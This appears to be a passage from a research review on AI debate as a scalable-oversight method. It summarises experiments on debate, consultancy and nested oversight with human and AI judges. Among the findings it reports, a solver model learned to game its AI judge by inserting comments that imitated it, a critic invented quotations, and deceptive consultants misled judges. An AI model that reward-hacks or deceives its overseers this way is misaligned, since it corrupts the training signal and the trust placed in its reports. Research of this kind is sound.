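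The pilot is weak evidence that independent checks are rare. Navaie coded all ten papers himself, and the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 27.8%. None of the ten was about scalable oversight. His measure also misses later checks, because a paper can't cite a replication that nobody has done yet. Burns and colleagues' paper on latent knowledge would fail this test, even though Farquhar and colleagues examined its method closely a year later and found serious problems. Navaie plans a larger study with a second coder, but it would need to follow papers after publication to catch later checks.

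That case also shows why conference acceptance isn't enough. Farquhar and colleagues used new experiments to demonstrate the problems, and conference reviewers rarely have time to run experiments.

Forum readers missed the error in the main theorem of prover-estimator debate. A conference might have found it sooner, but only if it had assigned the paper to someone who would spot it, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that authors shouldn't count on getting such a reviewer.

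Experiments can reveal few of a proposal's flaws while it is still only an argument. Amplification in 2016 and ELK in 2021 had no results to replicate, so criticism from other researchers was the only available check. This changed for debate between language models in 2022, when researchers began to measure whether debate helped judges find the right answer.

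## Whether debate helps judges: experiments from 2022 to 2026

Debate has the fullest experimental record of the three proposals, so it is the best case for checking whether an idea that gained attention through argument went on to work. The experiments measure whether a judge who knows less than the debaters picks the right answer more often after hearing them. They use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judge.

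### Readers who could look at the story

Sam Bowman's group at New York University ran the first two tests in 2022. People wrote the arguments, but the group hoped language models would later learn to write them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about short stories. The material came from a draft of QuALITY, the collection that Anthropic later used in its sandwiching test. Each argument came with up to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story.

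The workers did best when they saw the story and the extracts, and worst when they saw only the story. Adding the arguments didn't help. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. But the experiment was a weak test of debate, because the two writers never replied to each other.

Six months later, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). One question asked for the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some passengers. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

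The sixteen judges, chosen from 32 for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. They could already open the story and read the best quotations, so the debaters could tell them little that they couldn't find themselves.

### Judges who never saw the story

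Bowman's group then hid the story from the judge. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of the university's debate team. The debaters read the whole story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, the team devised consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant's answer was wrong half the time.

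*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions, about a story hidden from the judge, with language models as the debaters. Its human results come from 953 judgments by 21 judges.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
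| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate between people clearly helped judges in 2023, but debate between copies of GPT-4 was no better than consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, they still chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the dishonest consultant was human. GPT-4 also kept repeating quotations.

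The judges' scores show how much harm a skilled liar can do. If a judge ended up giving the right answer a probability of $p$ after asking for $t$ extra rounds, the score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so by this measure they would have done better to ignore the consultant and say 50%. They were right in 74% of consultancies, but confident mistakes lower the score heavily. A judge who assigned the right answer a probability of only 5% would score −4.3.

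Khan and colleagues got better debates from language models partly by making the debaters more persuasive. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges found the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants did. This supports the 2018 preprint's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about a short story. The result also depended on the verified quotations, because without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

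A later finding seems to contradict this one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when AI systems did the persuading than when people did, and suggested that the advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. But that experiment tested persuasion in conversation, which is closer to consultancy than to debate, and Khan and colleagues also found that persuasive skill did harm in consultancy. The results may differ because debaters face an opponent.

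Hiding the story was a fair change, because debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters. But it also made it easier for debate to help. Every genuine quotation gave the judge new evidence, so some of the improvement came from having two people search the story for relevant lines. In the human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. By contrast, a reviewer looking at the faulty file-opening function can already see all the code but has to notice what's wrong with it.

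### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

A judge who always believes a consultant will be right only 50% of the time, because the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer in half the sessions. Outside an experiment, an AI system would usually argue for the answer it considers correct. If it were right 90% of the time, a judge who always believed it would be too, and would become less accurate by switching to a debate that gives 84% accuracy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this condition when describing debate's advantage over consultancy.

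Michael and colleagues chose the rule so that consultancy would represent the worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Consultancy is therefore a reasonable baseline for someone worried about deceptive AI systems, but a poor one for a developer who wants to know whether debate would improve on a mostly honest assistant.

In a March 2024 Alignment Forum post, Fabien Roger proposed an alternative called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Later papers adopted it, so the post helped improve how researchers test debate.

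In consultancy, the judge also hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) added a setup in which two consultants argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, to separate the effect of hearing only one side from the effect of the two sides not responding to each other.

| What the judge heard | Easy questions correct | Hard questions correct |
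|---|---|---|
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Two opposing consultants, considered together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Judges were about nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single consultant, on both the easy and the hard questions. Adding a second consultant who argued the other side closed almost all of that gap on the easy questions and more than half of it on the hard ones. Judges were also about as accurate after a one-turn debate as after a two-turn debate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing both sides, and the remaining 3.7 points on the hard questions may come more from how the models were trained than from their replies to each other.

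### Code and logic puzzles with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using language models weaker than the debaters as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose at random which answer the consultant argued for. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and this comparison matters more to someone deciding whether to use debate.

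In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps in such cases, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers mainly compared this setup with open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic.

They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all is right 60% of the time. But that judge's macro-F1 is 0.375, the average of an F1 score of 0.75 for the correct solutions and 0 for the incorrect ones.

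| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the small changes in the other two could be due to chance. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections rather than check them. When the gpt-oss judge reached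 a correct verdict, it had checked the solution at least 67% of the time without a critic, but at most 31% of the time with one.

This explanation is plausible, but Elasky and colleagues found the pattern in only five pairings, and those pairings also contained the most capable models. A developer could easily test the explanation on a new task by measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate.

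The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the problems in the successful pairings. These pairings therefore worked more like showing a judge one good review than like the debate described in 2018, in which many turns narrow a long argument down to a step the judge can check. The theorems depend on that narrowing process, but none of these experiments tests it very well.

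### Larger gaps in ability

In most of these experiments the judge was only moderately weaker than the debaters, while the long-term worry is about systems far more capable than their supervisors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled how the success of oversight changes as this gap grows. The model gives each AI system Elo ratings, as used in chess, for general ability and for each of four oversight games. A system's rating in a game changes little while the system is too weak to play properly, then rises with general ability, and levels off once the system has mastered the game.

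The study also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Each smaller step is safer, but more steps mean more chances to fail. If one large step succeeds half the time, replacing it with two smaller steps that each succeed 80% of the time raises the overall chance of success to 64%. With five such steps, the chance would be 33%.

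With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about 91%, nested oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The games have different rules, so the percentages don't show that debate is five times as safe as looking for backdoors. Even in debate, oversight failed almost half the time, which would be a poor basis for trusting a dangerous system.

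### Training on the judge's verdicts

The 2018 proposal was to train AI systems on the judge's verdicts, but most later experiments only tested whether the verdicts were correct. Training is harder because the debaters can gradually learn what fools the judge. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge.

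In the comparison runs, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes it won. In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic, which received the remaining share. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in either kind of training.

Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

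At their best, the models solved 72.6% of new problems without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% after training on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. This two-point gain is modest. The stability matters more because, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, a developer without the correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training. But some of the stability may have come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as large and only half of each batch trained the solver.

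The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the team limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues concluded that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the debaters. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations, and letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Replies may therefore be useful in training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

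This is the closest test so far of the original idea, and the results are fairly encouraging. However, it needed a word limit that could stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

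People supervising real AI systems often have opinions before a debate begins, unlike judges of an invented story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) addressed this by having judges who already held strong views assess 121 claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported on 507 people who judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments.

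About half of the participants started with a false general belief. For example, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the narrower claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people giving the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

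The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. There were only two possible answers, so a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised accuracy from 41% to about 50%. If 92 people guessed at random, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 were right. The result is also far below the 90% accuracy that OpenAI's team wanted from its human debates in 2019.

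When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models had far less room to improve than people who started at 41%. In other runs, the researchers instructed the models to hold false beliefs, and debate significantly improved two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model told to believe something may just be playing a role, so these runs are weak evidence of how it would handle its own mistakes.

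Panels of AI judges had another weakness when every judge was a copy of the same model, because outvoted judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of those with seven members from 58.3% to 64.3%. A developer who uses AI judges would therefore do better to mix models than to add copies of one.

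### From known answers to research judgments

All these tests use questions with known answers, but some of the most important uses of oversight would not. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to supervise because most people can do them. The dangerous ones are those on which people make systematic errors.

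Developers are expected to hand more and more alignment research to AI systems, and someone will then have to decide whether the next system is safe, based on experiments that measure safety only indirectly. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they share a blind spot, they could all miss it as often as once in ten. Assuming independence could therefore understate the chance of a miss by a factor of 100, even if each test's error rate is reported accurately.

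Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate may not solve this problem, because existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related. A debate that narrows to one disputed step may never show the judge how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. The theory of prover-estimator debate works best for conclusions that rest on plenty of independent evidence, which a safety assessment may not have. Irving, who helped invent debate, is one of the paper's four authors.

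Mathematics, code and short stories are a reasonable place to start testing debate, but a poor guide to its hardest uses. A critic can refute a wrong program with an input that makes it fail, or a false claim about a story with a quotation. It's much less clear what would settle a dispute about whether a year of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. The debate experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, since none was designed to give the dishonest side an argument whose flaw its opponent couldn't locate.

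### When the attention and the results arrived

| Date | Attention to debate | Results with judges |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI's preprint, followed within days by a seminar and forum comments | An image classifier did better with pixels chosen by debaters |
| 2019–2020 | A team at OpenAI; a place among the "major contenders" in Hubinger's overview | Informal human debates, ending with obfuscated arguments |
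| April and October 2022 | | No benefit to readers who could see the story, in both studies by Parrish and colleagues |
| November 2023 | Google DeepMind's new theory of debate | A benefit with human debaters but not with GPT-4 |
| February 2024 | | A benefit with AI debaters and a hidden story |
| July 2024 | | Mixed results when the judge could see everything |
| April–May 2025 | The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch | Success falls as the gap in ability grows |
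| May 2026 | | Debate beats open consultancy in three of five pairings |
| August 2026 | | Training with a critic reduces cheating on mathematics |
| October 2026 | | People improve after a debate; AI judges vary |

Debate had attracted researchers for almost four years before anyone published a controlled test of whether it helped people judge answers, and that test found no benefit. The first clearly positive result came five and a half years after the 2018 preprint. The later results can't justify the confidence of people who backed debate in 2018, but they suggest the idea was worth testing.

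Funders outside the forums' usual circle paid for the first test. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge support from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation. After two negative results, Bowman's group continued the work because it thought the task might be at fault, and changed it. The third attempt succeeded, but it depended on researchers willing to keep trying, which less popular proposals such as market making didn't have.
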